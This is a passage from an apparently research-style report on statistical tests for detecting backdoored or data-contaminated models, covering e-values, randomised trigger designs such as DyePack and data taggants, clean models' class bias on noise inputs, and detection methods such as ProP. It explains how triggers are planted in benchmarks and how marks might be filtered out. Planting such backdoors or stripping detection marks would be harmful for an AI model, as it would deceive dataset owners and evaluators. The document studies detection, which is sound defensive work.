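Another uncounted choice is when to stop testing. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 queries on a named class, finds nothing at the 0.05 level, and runs another 1,000 before testing all 2,000 together. A clean model can now be flagged at either test, which raises the false-positive rate to about 8%.

The false positive rate rises with the number of looks at the data. Patra and Jha simulated trials with no real effect, in which the researchers tested after every ten pupils per group and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05. After ten looks, 19.5% of the trials had produced a false positive, and after 100 looks, 37.6% had. Lindon and Malek (2020) point out in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* that the rate reaches 100% if there is no limit on the number of looks.

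If the tester plans the looks in advance, a stricter threshold at each one can keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 0.05. With ten looks, a Bonferroni correction would use 0.005 each time. Designs from clinical trials divide the error rate less evenly. In Patra and Jha's example of two looks, the thresholds are about 0.005 halfway through and 0.048 at the end, so the final threshold is close to the 0.05 that a single test would use.

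E-values let the tester look at the results at any time, without a preset schedule. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) defines an e-value as a nonnegative test statistic whose expected value under the null is at most one. It works like the winnings from betting one unit against the null at fair odds. If the null is true, the probability that the e-value ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the tester looks. At α = 0.05, the tester can flag the model as soon as the e-value reaches 20.

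For a named class, a simple e-value compares a rate of 15% with the null rate of 10%. It starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 each time the model picks that class, and by 0.85/0.90 ≈ 0.944 each time it picks another. Under the null, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × (0.85/0.90) = 1, so the expected e-value stays at 1. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains that this is Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test without the lower boundary for accepting the null.

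Here is how the two approaches might treat a clean model that happens to start with a run of hits:

| Queries so far | Hits | Ordinary p-value | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 28 | 0.04 | 4.6 |
| 400 | 47 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 104 | 0.35 | 0.0001 |

A tester who stops at the first p-value below 0.05 flags this model after 200 queries. The e-value stays well below 20 at each of these checks and falls as more results come in.

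This protection reduces power somewhat. After all 1,000 queries, case A has an e-value of 19.7, just below the threshold of 20, although its ordinary p-value for a named class is 0.0013. In Patra and Jha's simulation with a real effect, a test planned for 200 pupils per group detected the effect in 52% of trials, while their e-value method had detected it in only 21% by the same sample size. Strong effects, however, end the test early. If hits arrive evenly at a rate of 30%, as in case B, the e-value passes 20 after about 37 queries.

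When nobody has named a class, the tester can calculate an e-value for each class and average them. The average is also an e-value, even though the counts are dependent, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. With ten classes, a single large e-value must reach about 200 to bring the average to 20. Case A's average is only about 2.

Lindon and Malek's test covers all the classes together. It divides the probability of the observed data under a weighted mixture of alternatives by its probability under the null, and the tester rejects the null when this ratio reaches 1/α. The ratio depends heavily on the weights. If every possible set of class probabilities gets equal weight, case A's ratio is about 0.000002, which favours the null, because most of those alternatives are far more lopsided than case A. Lindon and Malek suggest concentrating the weights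 near the null when the tester expects small departures.

They also prove that the test will eventually reject any false null, so e-values do not protect a clean model with uneven true rates from a false alarm. The simple e-value above, for example, tends to grow whenever the model's true rate for the class exceeds about 12.4%.

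## Experiments with randomly assigned classes, where the expected rate is known exactly

Clean models that favour some classes make the uniform null false, and none of the corrections so far can fix that. But the uniform null is true for every clean model, even one that always gives the same answer, if the tester draws the expected class at random, keeps it secret, and checks whether the model's answer matches it. Dataset owners use this design to find out whether somebody trained a model on their data. For them, a clean model is one that learned nothing from the marked data.

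### Why the model's bias drops out

Suppose a model picks class k on some query with probability q_k. These probabilities add up to 1 but can be as uneven as you like. The tester draws a class T, giving each of the K classes probability 1/K, independently of the model. The probability that the model's answer matches the draw is then

P(match) = Σ q_k · P(T = k) = (1/K) · Σ q_k = 1/K.

For example, a ten-class model that labels every noise image "frog" matches only if the tester drew "frog", which has a probability of one in ten. The proof assumes only that the model is independent of the draw.

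The sample size is now the number of draws, not the number of queries. If the tester draws one class and runs 1,000 noise images, the frog model matches on all 1,000 with probability 0.1 and on none with probability 0.9, so even a perfect score has a p-value of 0.1. If the tester instead draws a new class for each image, the number of matches is binomial with 1,000 trials and probability 1/10. A count of 130 then has a p-value of 0.00134, as in case A, whichever classes the model prefers.

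Zhang, Das and colleagues prove a more general version in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024). In their example, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article. To test a model, the publisher ranks all possible numbers by how well the model predicts them. At most k numbers can be in the top k, so a clean model ranks the published number there with probability at most k divided by the number of possibilities. Without a random draw, the publisher could only compare the article with other texts, and a clean model might happen to behave unusually on that article.

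### DyePack

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are public sets of test questions. A model that has trained on the questions gets an inflated score. In *DyePack*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for a single pass on part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question. The model's accuracy on the same questions rose from 16.1% to 47.5%.

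DyePack marks such models with a backdoor, much as banks hide dye among banknotes to mark thieves. In a first demonstration, Cheng and colleagues added a short phrase to a tenth of the questions and gave option A as the correct answer to those questions. After one pass of training, the model chose A on 97.5% of the questions with the phrase, up from 9.2% before training.

One backdoor is not enough to accuse anybody. Some models fall back on a favourite option when they are unsure, and a randomly drawn target will be that option 10% of the time. The full method therefore uses several triggers:

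1. The benchmark's owner writes B trigger phrases and divides the possible answers into K classes, such as the options of a multiple-choice question.
2. For each trigger, the owner draws a target class at random, independently of the other draws.
3. The owner mixes questions containing the triggers, with the targets as their "correct" answers, into the genuine questions and publishes the whole set.
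4. To check a model, the owner finds its most frequent answer to the questions with each trigger. If this is the trigger's target, it counts as a match.

A clean model's most frequent answers don't depend on the owner's draws. Each trigger therefore matches with probability 1/K, independently of the others, and the number of matches among the B triggers is binomial. Because only the most frequent answer counts, a model can match a trigger without learning the backdoor perfectly. In an experiment with two triggers, a contaminated version of Qwen-2.5 gave the target answer on only 77% of the marked questions but still matched both triggers.

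### A threshold by hand, and the results

Suppose the owner uses eight triggers and ten classes, and sets alpha at 0.01. The probabilities for a clean model are:

- no matches: 0.9⁸ = 0.4305
- one match: 8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁷ = 0.3826
- two matches: 28 × 0.1² × 0.9⁶ = 0.1488
- three matches: 56 × 0.1³ × 0.9⁵ = 0.0331

The probabilities of zero, one and two matches add up to 0.9619, so the probability of three or more is 0.0381, which is too high. Subtracting the 0.0331 for exactly three leaves 0.0050 for four or more. The threshold is therefore four matches, and the false-positive rate is 0.50%. At an alpha of 0.001, the threshold would be five. The smallest p-value the design can produce is (1/K)^B, or 10⁻⁸ here.

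Cheng and colleagues tested five language models, each in a clean version and a version they had trained on the marked benchmark for one pass. Besides MMLU-Pro, they used Big-Bench-Hard, which they divided into seven answer classes, and Alpaca, a set of open-ended requests. They also mixed the MMLU-Pro questions with a larger amount of other training data. This table gives the results with eight triggers, with the models in the order Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Gemma:

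| Marked data | Classes | Threshold at alpha = 0.01 | Matches, contaminated | Matches, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 4 | 8, 7, 8, 8, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Big-Bench-Hard | 7 | 5 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Alpaca | 10 | 4 | 4, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| MMLU-Pro, mixed | 10 | 4 | 6, 7, 8, 8, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 |

Every contaminated model reaches the threshold, and no clean model has more than one match. Alpaca shows how little the model's bias matters. It has no answer options, so the classes are nine specific opening phrases, such as "Ah, an interesting one!", and a tenth class for every other opening. A clean model's answers presumably almost all fall in the tenth class, but its chance of matching a random target is still one in ten.

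Cheng and colleagues emphasise false-positive rates much lower than 0.50%, but an owner could not have counted on them in advance. For MMLU-Pro they report 0.000073%, the probability that a clean model matches at least seven of eight triggers. Seven was the lowest count among the contaminated models, and nobody could have known before the test that a threshold of seven would catch them all. For Alpaca they report 0.127%, from an experiment in which Llama-2 matched four of six triggers. It matched two when there were four triggers (p = 5.2%) and four when there were eight (p = 0.50%; the paper's table prints 5.02%, but its formula gives 0.502%). Six triggers gave the best result of the five numbers they tried, but a real owner has to choose one number before publishing.

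False alarms can also be correlated when many models are tested against one release. The owner draws the targets only once, and the 0.50% is an average over all the draws the owner could have made. If option A comes up for four of the eight triggers, every clean model that always falls back on A will be flagged, so ten such flags would be no stronger evidence than one. Something like this may have happened in the MMLU-Pro experiment with a single trigger, where two of the five clean models, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral, matched the target, compared with an expected average of one in ten.

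The mathematical guarantee does not cover the test's power, which depends on whether training plants the backdoor. Cheng and colleagues found that training planted it less effectively with smaller benchmarks, which usually did better with fewer triggers. Their largest mixture had only 1.6 million tokens, and they lacked the computing power to try the billions used in pretraining. A developer might also remove the backdoor, although this would make training more expensive.

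### Data taggants

*Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El Mhamdi, 2025) applies random assignment to image classifiers, using pure noise as the queries. The owner of an image dataset generates secret "keys", each a random-pixel image paired with a randomly drawn label. The keys never appear in the published data. Instead, the owner slightly alters 0.1% of the real images, leaving their labels unchanged, so that a model trained on them is more likely to give the keys their secret labels.

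The test counts a key as a hit if its label is among the model's top ten predictions. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a clean model has a 1% chance of a hit on each key, even if it assigns nearly all noise images to the same few classes. With ten keys, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution with a success probability of 0.01. The probability of at least one hit is 9.6%, and the probability of at least two is 0.43%. Bouaziz and colleagues give a false-positive rate of 0.4%, which is correct for a threshold of two hits. But their stated rule, a hit rate of at least 10%, would flag a model after one hit.

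Bouaziz and colleagues trained four models on the marked dataset, and on average 8.75 of the ten keys were hits. The probability of getting eight hits by chance is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The models were as accurate on ordinary images as models trained on unmarked data. They also tested a rival method called data isotopes, which assumes that a clean model responds similarly to marked and unmarked images. That method detected 53% of the models trained on marked data and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones.

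Two details make the null distribution less certain, though not by enough to change the result. The first is that the owner generated 20 keys and kept the ten for which the alterations seemed to work best. If the labels of those ten tended to be ones that models already favour for noise, a clean model's chance of a hit would be above 1%. It is safe to calculate as if the owner had tested all 20 keys, because the ten kept cannot have more hits than the full set. This raises the false-positive rate for two hits to 1.7%, and the p-value for eight hits to about 10⁻¹¹.

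Second, the paper combines the four models' p-values into a single p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰, using a formula that assumes they are independent. The four models seem to have used the same keys, so four clean models with the same preferences would score hits on the same keys. With one set of ten keys, the p-value cannot go below (1/100)¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰, no matter how many models the owner tests.

The marks also transfer poorly between different types of network. When the owner prepared them with a ResNet and the suspect model was a small vision transformer with a different training recipe, each run had just one hit, which is not enough for a flag at the 0.05 level.

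The same test works for language models. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) drew secret responses at random from a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens. A random token is among a clean model's top 20 predictions about once in 2,500 tries. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and four secrets of five tokens each, the p-value was about 10⁻⁵⁵. But an off-the-shelf quality filter classified all the marked texts as low quality, so a developer could easily have removed them.

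### Keeping the draw independent

A clean model's output can depend on the random draw even if its developer never used the marked data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list. A model trained on the web without the books would still give "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than the names she didn't pick, because so many other pages mention him. A benchmark would have the same problem if people repeated its planted answers when discussing the marked questions online. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using a random string with no useful content, hidden where only web crawlers are likely to read it.

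The owner also has to make the draw before publishing, so neither DyePack nor data taggants can protect a dataset that is already public. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends that benchmark makers randomise in another way, by holding back a randomly chosen share of the questions. If a model trained on neither part, its results on the two should differ only by chance. According to the paper, the widely used benchmarks ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU have no such held-back part.

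### Backdoors planted by somebody else

These methods detect whether a model has learned the tester's own secret assignment. They cannot find an attacker's backdoor, because the attacker chose its target class and the tester did not randomise it. Suppose the tester draws one of ten classes at random anyway, and flags the model if it picks that class most often on noise. The false-positive rate is exactly 10%, but the draw is also independent of the attacker's choice, so the test flags backdoored models 10% of the time too and cannot distinguish them from clean ones.

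Random assignment can still help researchers who evaluate a screening method on backdoors they plant themselves. Suppose they train 20 ten-class models, draw a target class for each one at random, and use the method to name each model's most suspicious class. A method that cannot detect the backdoors will name the right class for two of the 20 models on average, whatever its biases. It will be right for seven or more only 0.24% of the time. If every backdoor had the same target, a method that tends to name that class for any model would look successful.

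A high score in this experiment would show that the method can find a planted target, but it would not measure the method's false-positive rate. The method could identify the right class in all 20 backdoored models and still flag most clean ones, because every clean model also has a most suspicious class.

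## Measurements of clean models: how often they favour one class

Every clean model has a most suspicious class, so a tester needs to know how much that class usually stands out. Researchers have measured this in image classifiers and language models, mostly for reasons unrelated to backdoors. Many of these models favoured one class far more than the 30% in case B.

### Untrained networks

A network can favour a class before any training. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2024) studied networks with random weights. They write G_c for the share of a dataset that such a network assigns to class c, which is the class-selection frequency with the dataset as the query set. In one experiment, they ran photographs of cats and dogs through small untrained networks. Networks with tanh activations and average pooling usually split the photographs about evenly, while those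 with ReLU activations and max pooling usually gave them all the same label.

The explanation starts from the class scores, the highest of which decides the label. Across different inputs, the score for class c varies around an average, μ_c, which depends on the random weights and so differs from class to class. If these averages are close together compared with the variation across inputs, every class wins about equally often. If they are far apart, the class with the highest average wins almost every time. Francazi and colleagues measure this with a ratio:

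γ = (variance of μ_c across random initialisations) / (variance of the score across inputs)

For two classes and a very wide network, their formulas give G_0 = Φ(√γ · Z). Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and Z is a standard normal variable whose value each network's random weights determine. When γ is zero, every network splits the data evenly. When γ is 1, G_0 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and larger values of γ push it towards 0 or 1.

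In a network with one hidden layer, the bias appears exactly when the hidden units' average output is not zero. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so its average output is positive. Max pooling and inputs that are not centred on zero can also create the bias or strengthen it. Adding layers strengthens the bias only if it already exists.

Averaged over all random initialisations, each of the two classes still gets half the data. The theory therefore predicts that individual networks favour one class, but that the favoured class varies from network to network. Testing one network on more data does not bring the share it assigns to each class closer to a half.

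Training has to remove most of this bias on ordinary images, because a biased model cannot be accurate. On a balanced dataset with K classes, Francazi and colleagues show that

accuracy ≤ 1 − (max G_c − 1/K).

A ten-class model with 95% accuracy can assign at most 15% of a balanced test set to any one class. This limit doesn't apply to noise images, which have no correct labels and so don't count towards accuracy.

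### Noise images

Dai (2020), in *What do CNN neurons learn*, found that each network put nearly all noise images in a single class, though Dai had expected them to scatter across the classes. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten equally common classes. A network trained only on the cats and dogs labelled 100% of noise images "cat", and one trained on planes and dogs labelled 99.7% "plane". A network trained on all ten classes labelled nearly all of them "bird". Dai then retrained the ten-class network from different random weights and tried other architectures, including VGG-16, and every noise image was still labelled "bird".

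Dai concluded that the preference comes from the dataset. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, found a less uniform pattern. They ran 100 noise images through each of four CIFAR-10 networks, and 1,000 through each of four networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

| Network | Training data | Most frequent class | Share of noise images |
|---|---|---|---|
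| DenseNet40 | CIFAR-10 | cat | 100% |
| PyramidNet110 | CIFAR-10 | cat | 95% |
| DiaResNet164 | CIFAR-10 | cat | 77% |
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 | bird | 100% |
| BN-Inception | ImageNet | chain mail | 99.3% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | doormat | 98.9% |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | prayer rug | 93.6% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | window screen | 78.8% |

The CIFAR-10 networks predicted only "cat" and "bird", so they seem to share a tendency that comes from the data. But the more common of the two predictions differed between networks, and each ImageNet network favoured a different class.

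A rule that flags any model with a class above 30% would flag all eight clean models. If these models were an independent sample of the clean models a tester might meet, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the rule's false-positive rate would be 69%. Erichson and colleagues described the target class of their backdoored model as a "sink" for noisy images. These results show that clean models can also have sinks, at least for images of pure noise.

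Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, used far more queries. A network trained on handwritten digits classified most of a million noise images as "8". They also ran a million noise patterns through several ImageNet networks. GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet each assigned every pattern to a single class, and ResNet152 assigned none to 564 of the 1,000 classes. These patterns were much smaller than the networks' training images and were built from wavelets, so full-size noise with independent pixels might give different numbers.

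Nobody has a tested explanation for which class wins. Dai ruled out the constant that the last layer adds to each class's score, because "bird" did not have the largest constant and the rest of the score was not small. The constant would decide the winner only if noise activated none of the network's feature detectors. Menn and colleagues suggest that cats and birds appear in so many shapes and postures that the network uses them as a default for anything unrecognisable. They also note that the four ImageNet favourites all contain simple patterns such as grids and squares.

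### Dominant labels under universal perturbations

Perturbed photographs can also end up in one class. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) searched for a single faint pattern that changes a network's label for most images when added to them. Their patterns changed between 78% and 94% of labels on six ImageNet networks. The search did not aim at any particular class, but on GoogLeNet most images moved to a few "dominant labels". They hypothesise that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. This report's introduction used the same idea to explain why a backdoor might show without its trigger, but these networks had no backdoor.

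*FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) measured how strongly nine clean ImageNet networks favour particular classes when images are perturbed. Its dominance ratio D_k is the share of perturbed images that a network assigns to its k most frequent classes. If all 1,000 classes were equally frequent, D₁ would be 0.1%.

| Network | D₁ | D₃ | D₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 35.2% | 53.7% | 60.6% |
| ResNet50 | 51.2% | 82.8% | 91.6% |
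| DeiT-S | 63.8% | 72.4% | 74.1% |
| DeiT-Ti | 78.1% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
| DeiT-B | 79.3% | 80.4% | 81.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.2% | 83.7% | 84.5% |
| ResNet152 | 86.4% | 91.5% | 93.2% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| VGG19 | 93.5% | 94.3% | 94.8% |

GoogLeNet and the two VGG networks all favoured "brain coral", and the other six each had a different favourite. Each network's favourite was also the class it assigned to the perturbation pattern alone.

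Ye and colleagues attribute this to "neural collapse". Late in training, a network's internal representations of all images in a class become nearly identical. A single perturbation can then push them all in the same direction, and so into the same class.

These ratios probably overstate what a tester would see with random perturbations, because Ye and colleagues optimised each pattern to disrupt the network. Each ratio comes from one pattern, so it is a single observation of how the network responds to such patterns, despite the 50,000 test images. When Ye and colleagues aimed the search at ten other classes on VGG16, they sent between 73% and 84% of images to the chosen class each time. A search can therefore find patterns that push a clean network towards many classes.

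### Language models

A language model works as a classifier when a prompt asks it to choose between fixed labels. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, gave five models prompts with a few labelled example sentences and a new sentence to label. They tried 20 pairs of label words with 200 new sentences each, half for each label. This table shows how often the models chose the first word of five of the pairs, with eight examples in the prompt:

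| Label words | LLaDA | LLaDA-Instruct | iLLaDA | Llama-3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle/square | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| strong/weak | 49% | 47% | 48% | 59% | 48% |
| yes/no | 46% | 57% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| rich/poor | 100% | 100% | 48% | 99% | 50% |
| safe/unsafe | 35% | 30% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

All five models favoured "circle", but for most pairs the result depended on the model. LLaDA-Instruct, a further-trained version of LLaDA, often had the same preferences as LLaDA. iLLaDA, which was trained separately from scratch, favoured different words. Much of the bias exists even without examples in the prompt. In 33 of 45 cases of collapse, the model already leaned towards the winning word when the prompt contained only the new sentence.

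Language models show a similar bias towards certain answer positions in multiple-choice questions. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) measured this bias with "null prompts", the closest equivalent of noise images, which tell the model to choose between random letters without asking a question. With four options, five of the eight models tested chose the first position most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the last most often. The results imply that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash each had at least one position that they chose no more than 0.4% of the time. With five options, some models favoured different positions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, switched from the first position to the end of the list.

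Other studies also find that the favourite depends on the model and the task:

- *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) asked models to write multiple-choice questions. LLaMA models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C.
- *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided D.
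- The question-answering system in *PageRecall* (2026) had the opposite bias. It chose D for 22 of 50 questions and A for only eight, although the correct answers were probably spread almost evenly. A chi-square test against equal shares gives a p-value of about 0.015.
- *Failure to Mix* (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of words at random. All of them favoured "1" over "0" except Qwen 3, which had a strong preference for whichever word came first.
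- *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) asked for a random whole number from −10 to 10. Kimi-k2.5 spread its answers fairly evenly when the request was in English but collapsed completely when it was in Chinese.

Researchers have corrected for such biases since GPT-3. According to Jeong and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues estimated GPT-3's fixed preferences by giving it inputs without information, such as "N/A", and then adjusted its answers. In Guo and Yuan's experiments, this correction repaired only 16 of 45 collapsed cases, while subtracting the model's average preference over the whole batch of test sentences restored balance in all 45. Subtracting the average works for improving accuracy but would not help with screening, because it would presumably remove a preference planted by an attacker just as well as one that arose without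 an attack.

### What a 30% share is worth

Case B's 300 hits in 1,000 are overwhelming evidence against the uniform null, under which the model picks every class 10% of the time. But none of the clean networks that Menn and colleagues tested picked every class equally often either, so the result is little help in judging whether the model has a backdoor.

As an extreme example, suppose every clean ten-class model puts all its noise images in one class, and each class is equally likely to be the one favoured. One clean model in ten would then put all its noise images in the named class, so the p-value for case B would be 0.1. If nobody had named a class, every clean model would look more suspicious than case B.

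Whether 30% is unusual also depends on the class. If the model is like Dai's networks, 30% would be surprisingly low for "bird" but very high for "truck". A tester therefore needs to know each class's average share among clean models and how much that share varies between models.

### A two-level model

A simple way to describe this variation is to let chance enter twice:

1. Each clean model has its own probability q of picking the named class. Across clean models, q has mean p and variance ρp(1 − p), where ρ is between 0 and 1.
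2. The tester runs T independent queries, and the model picks the class with probability q on each.

The variance of the class's share is the average sampling variance plus the variance of q:

Var(share) = E[q(1 − q)]/T + Var(q) = p(1 − p)[1/T + ρ(1 − 1/T)].

When ρ = 0, all clean models have the same q and the formula gives the ordinary binomial variance. When ρ is larger, the results are overdispersed, meaning clean models vary more than random sampling of queries would explain. As T grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks to zero but the second approaches ρ, so the variance never falls below ρp(1 − p), however many queries the tester runs.

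With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the standard deviation of the share is:

| Queries per model | If all clean models have q = 0.1 | With ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.073 |
| 1,000 | 0.0095 | 0.068 |
| 100,000 | 0.00095 | 0.067 |

The calculation is the same as for near-identical queries, except that all the queries to one model form a single group. With ρ = 0.05, a thousand queries to one model give about as much information about clean models in general as 20 independent queries, each to a different clean model.

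To calculate p-values, the tester also needs the shape of the distribution of q. A common choice is the beta distribution, which makes the count beta-binomial. With the same p and ρ, case A's p-value for a named class rises from 0.00134 to about 0.28. Case B's rises from below 10⁻⁶⁷ to about 0.013, and if nobody named the class in advance, a Bonferroni correction for ten classes raises it to about 0.13.

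The threshold of 124 hits has a false-positive rate of 0.79% under the uniform null, but it would flag about 30% of clean models. With 100,000 queries, a test against the uniform null at the 0.01 level would flag even more, about 41%, because it would detect much smaller departures from 10%.

The conclusion depends heavily on ρ, and the value 0.05 is only an illustration. With 1,000 queries, case B is 6.4 standard deviations above the mean if ρ is 0.01, but only 1.5 if ρ is 0.2.

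Estimates of ρ from published measurements vary widely. The formula gives roughly 0.005 for "strong/weak" and 0.36 for "yes/no" in the table from Guo and Yuan. It gives about 0.99 when applied to the share of noise images that Menn and colleagues' four CIFAR-10 networks labelled "cat". These estimates are very rough because each comes from only four or five models. The models also differ in architecture or training, so models trained with one recipe might vary less.

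A single p and ρ will not fit every class either. Clean CIFAR-10 networks seem to assign a high average share of noise inputs to "bird" and "cat" and a very low share to "truck". Dai's retrained networks barely differed from one another, since they all chose "bird". The uniform null fails for those networks because its mean of 10% is wrong, and adding overdispersion around that mean would not fix it.

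### What the clean distribution depends on

The evidence points to at least four influences, though some of it comes from untrained or partly trained networks:

- **Type of query.** Researchers have measured this directly in language models, where changing the number of options or the language of the prompt changed the preferences of the same model. Image classifiers that are accurate on balanced photographs can still put all noise in one class. It is an inference that results for noise images will not carry over to internal disturbances.
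- **Architecture.** In untrained networks, the activation function, pooling and depth all affect the bias, and *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) links it to the position of the normalisation layers. Trained networks with different architectures often have different favourites. But Menn and colleagues and Ye and colleagues each tested one network per architecture, so some of those differences could come from random initialisation.
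- **Class balance.** *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) shows mathematically that simple networks lean towards the more common class early in training. A fully trained network might keep this tendency for noise, which it has never learned to classify, but that is an inference. Imbalance cannot explain Dai's "bird" result, because CIFAR-10 has equally many images of every class.
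- **Training recipe.** *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) found that cross-entropy, the standard loss function for classifiers, quickly reduced the initial bias. With another loss function, the class that the untrained network favoured stayed dominant. The differences between LLaDA and iLLaDA also suggest that training matters, though they don't show which part of it. Nobody in these studies measured how the recipe affects the spread of noise counts among otherwise identical image classifiers.

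The null distribution for a suspect model therefore has to come from clean reference models that match it in all four respects and are tested with the same query set.

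## Controlled experiments that count a suspect model's choices

Researchers who train both clean and backdoored models know which is which, so they can check whether counting a model's choices tells them apart. Since 2020 they have tried this with noisy images, altered neurons, noise in every layer and random inputs to a network's last layers. Most of these experiments show a wide gap between clean and backdoored models. The evidence on false-positive rates is much weaker, because in many of the experiments researchers tested few clean models or set the threshold after seeing the results.

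### Noise in the input

Erichson and colleagues, who described the target class as a sink for noisy images, measure the effect with a "titration score". The name comes from the chemist's procedure of adding a solution little by little until a reaction occurs. The tester feeds the network images with noise of standard deviation σ and calculates

T = (number of noisy images whose highest class probability exceeds γ) / (number of noisy images),

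where γ is a cutoff such as 0.95. The score counts confident predictions and ignores which class they name, so it is not a class-selection frequency. This may be an advantage. Some of Menn and colleagues' clean networks put all their noise images in one class, but a network can do that while giving the winning class only a modest probability. A test based on confidence might pass such a network where a count would flag it.

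This table shows the titration score for pure noise images at γ = 0.95, with a small square patch as the trigger. CIFAR-100 is a 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10.

| Network and training data | σ | Clean model | Backdoored models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 4 | 11.1% | 65.9% to 96.6% (five models) |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.9% | 93.6% to 99.9% (five models) |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.4% | 96.0% to 99.9% (five models) |
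| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.0% | 98.8% and 99.9% |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.3% | 43.6% to 99.9% (three models) |

Another 15 models, with a watermark as the trigger, all scored 100%. Erichson and colleagues also varied the brightness of the trigger in the training images. When the trigger was too faint, the network did not learn the backdoor and the score stayed low. As the trigger got brighter, its success rate and the score both jumped. This is good evidence that the backdoor itself raises the score.

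The evidence on clean models comes from only five networks, one per row. Even if a test raises no false alarms on five independent clean models, the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate is 45%. Erichson and colleagues also chose σ separately for each row, at a level where the clean and backdoored models differed greatly. The chosen values range from 4 to 100, so a tester with a new type of network would need clean and backdoored examples of it to choose σ.

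Early in training, a clean ResNet-18 gave more confident predictions as the noise increased, much as a backdoored model does. The effect weakened with further training, so a clean model whose training ended too soon might raise a false alarm.

### Altered neurons

The experiment in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* disturbs the network instead of the image, multiplying each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias (a constant added to the neuron's input) by 1 + ξ. The values of δ and ξ can differ between neurons but must lie between −ε and ε. An optimiser searches for the values that most increase the network's errors on ordinary images.

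The paper proposes a reason why the backdoored networks' errors went mostly to class 0, the target. The neurons that respond to the trigger barely activate on ordinary images. Larger weights and biases can activate them without the trigger, and the network then outputs the target class.

Class imbalance in the poisoned training data is another possible explanation. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. One of the attacks relabelled 5% of the images from the other nine classes as the target, which left 7,250 images in the target class and 4,750 in each of the others. A network might favour the largest class when disturbed, even without a backdoor.

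To test whether class imbalance explained the skew towards the target class, the researchers trained a clean network on equally unbalanced data, replacing the mislabelled images with extra genuine images of the target class. They also tested a network backdoored by an attack that leaves the classes balanced. The clean network trained on unbalanced data had almost the same error rate as the ordinary clean one, and it chose the target class much less often than the backdoored network with the same imbalance. When the backdoored network trained on balanced classes made an error, it still usually chose the target class. Imbalance therefore cannot explain most of the skew.

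The comparison covers only two clean and three backdoored networks. The published error bars come from five random runs, which seem to be repeated searches on the same networks. If so, the error bars show how precisely the experiment measured each network, but not how much networks differ.

All three backdoors also targeted class 0, so a general tendency towards class 0 in this type of network could produce the same result. The two clean networks are the only evidence against this explanation. The paper uses the effect to find and remove suspicious neurons, so it doesn't propose a threshold for flagging models.

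### Noise in every layer: ProP

ProP, the method of Ren and Li, comes closest to a pure counting test. It adds random noise to the output of every layer:

a = φ(z) + noise,

where z is what the layer computes from the previous layer's output, φ is its activation function and a is what it passes on. The noise follows a normal distribution with a variance of 10,000, or a standard deviation of 100. The tester runs many random inputs, which can be photographs or pure noise, and calculates the class-selection frequency of each class k, written P(k).

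Ren and Li found that once the noise variance reached about 4, P(k) no longer depended on the input or the exact noise level. Each network had its own fixed distribution, which they compare to a fingerprint. Backdoored networks chose the target class in nearly every run, while clean networks spread their choices more widely. These clean networks behaved differently from the ones that put almost all noise images in one class. Both findings could be right, since noise inside a network may affect it differently from noise in its input.

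To turn the distribution into one number, Ren and Li define a "benign score":

β = (1 − p_max) × (s_rest / s_all).

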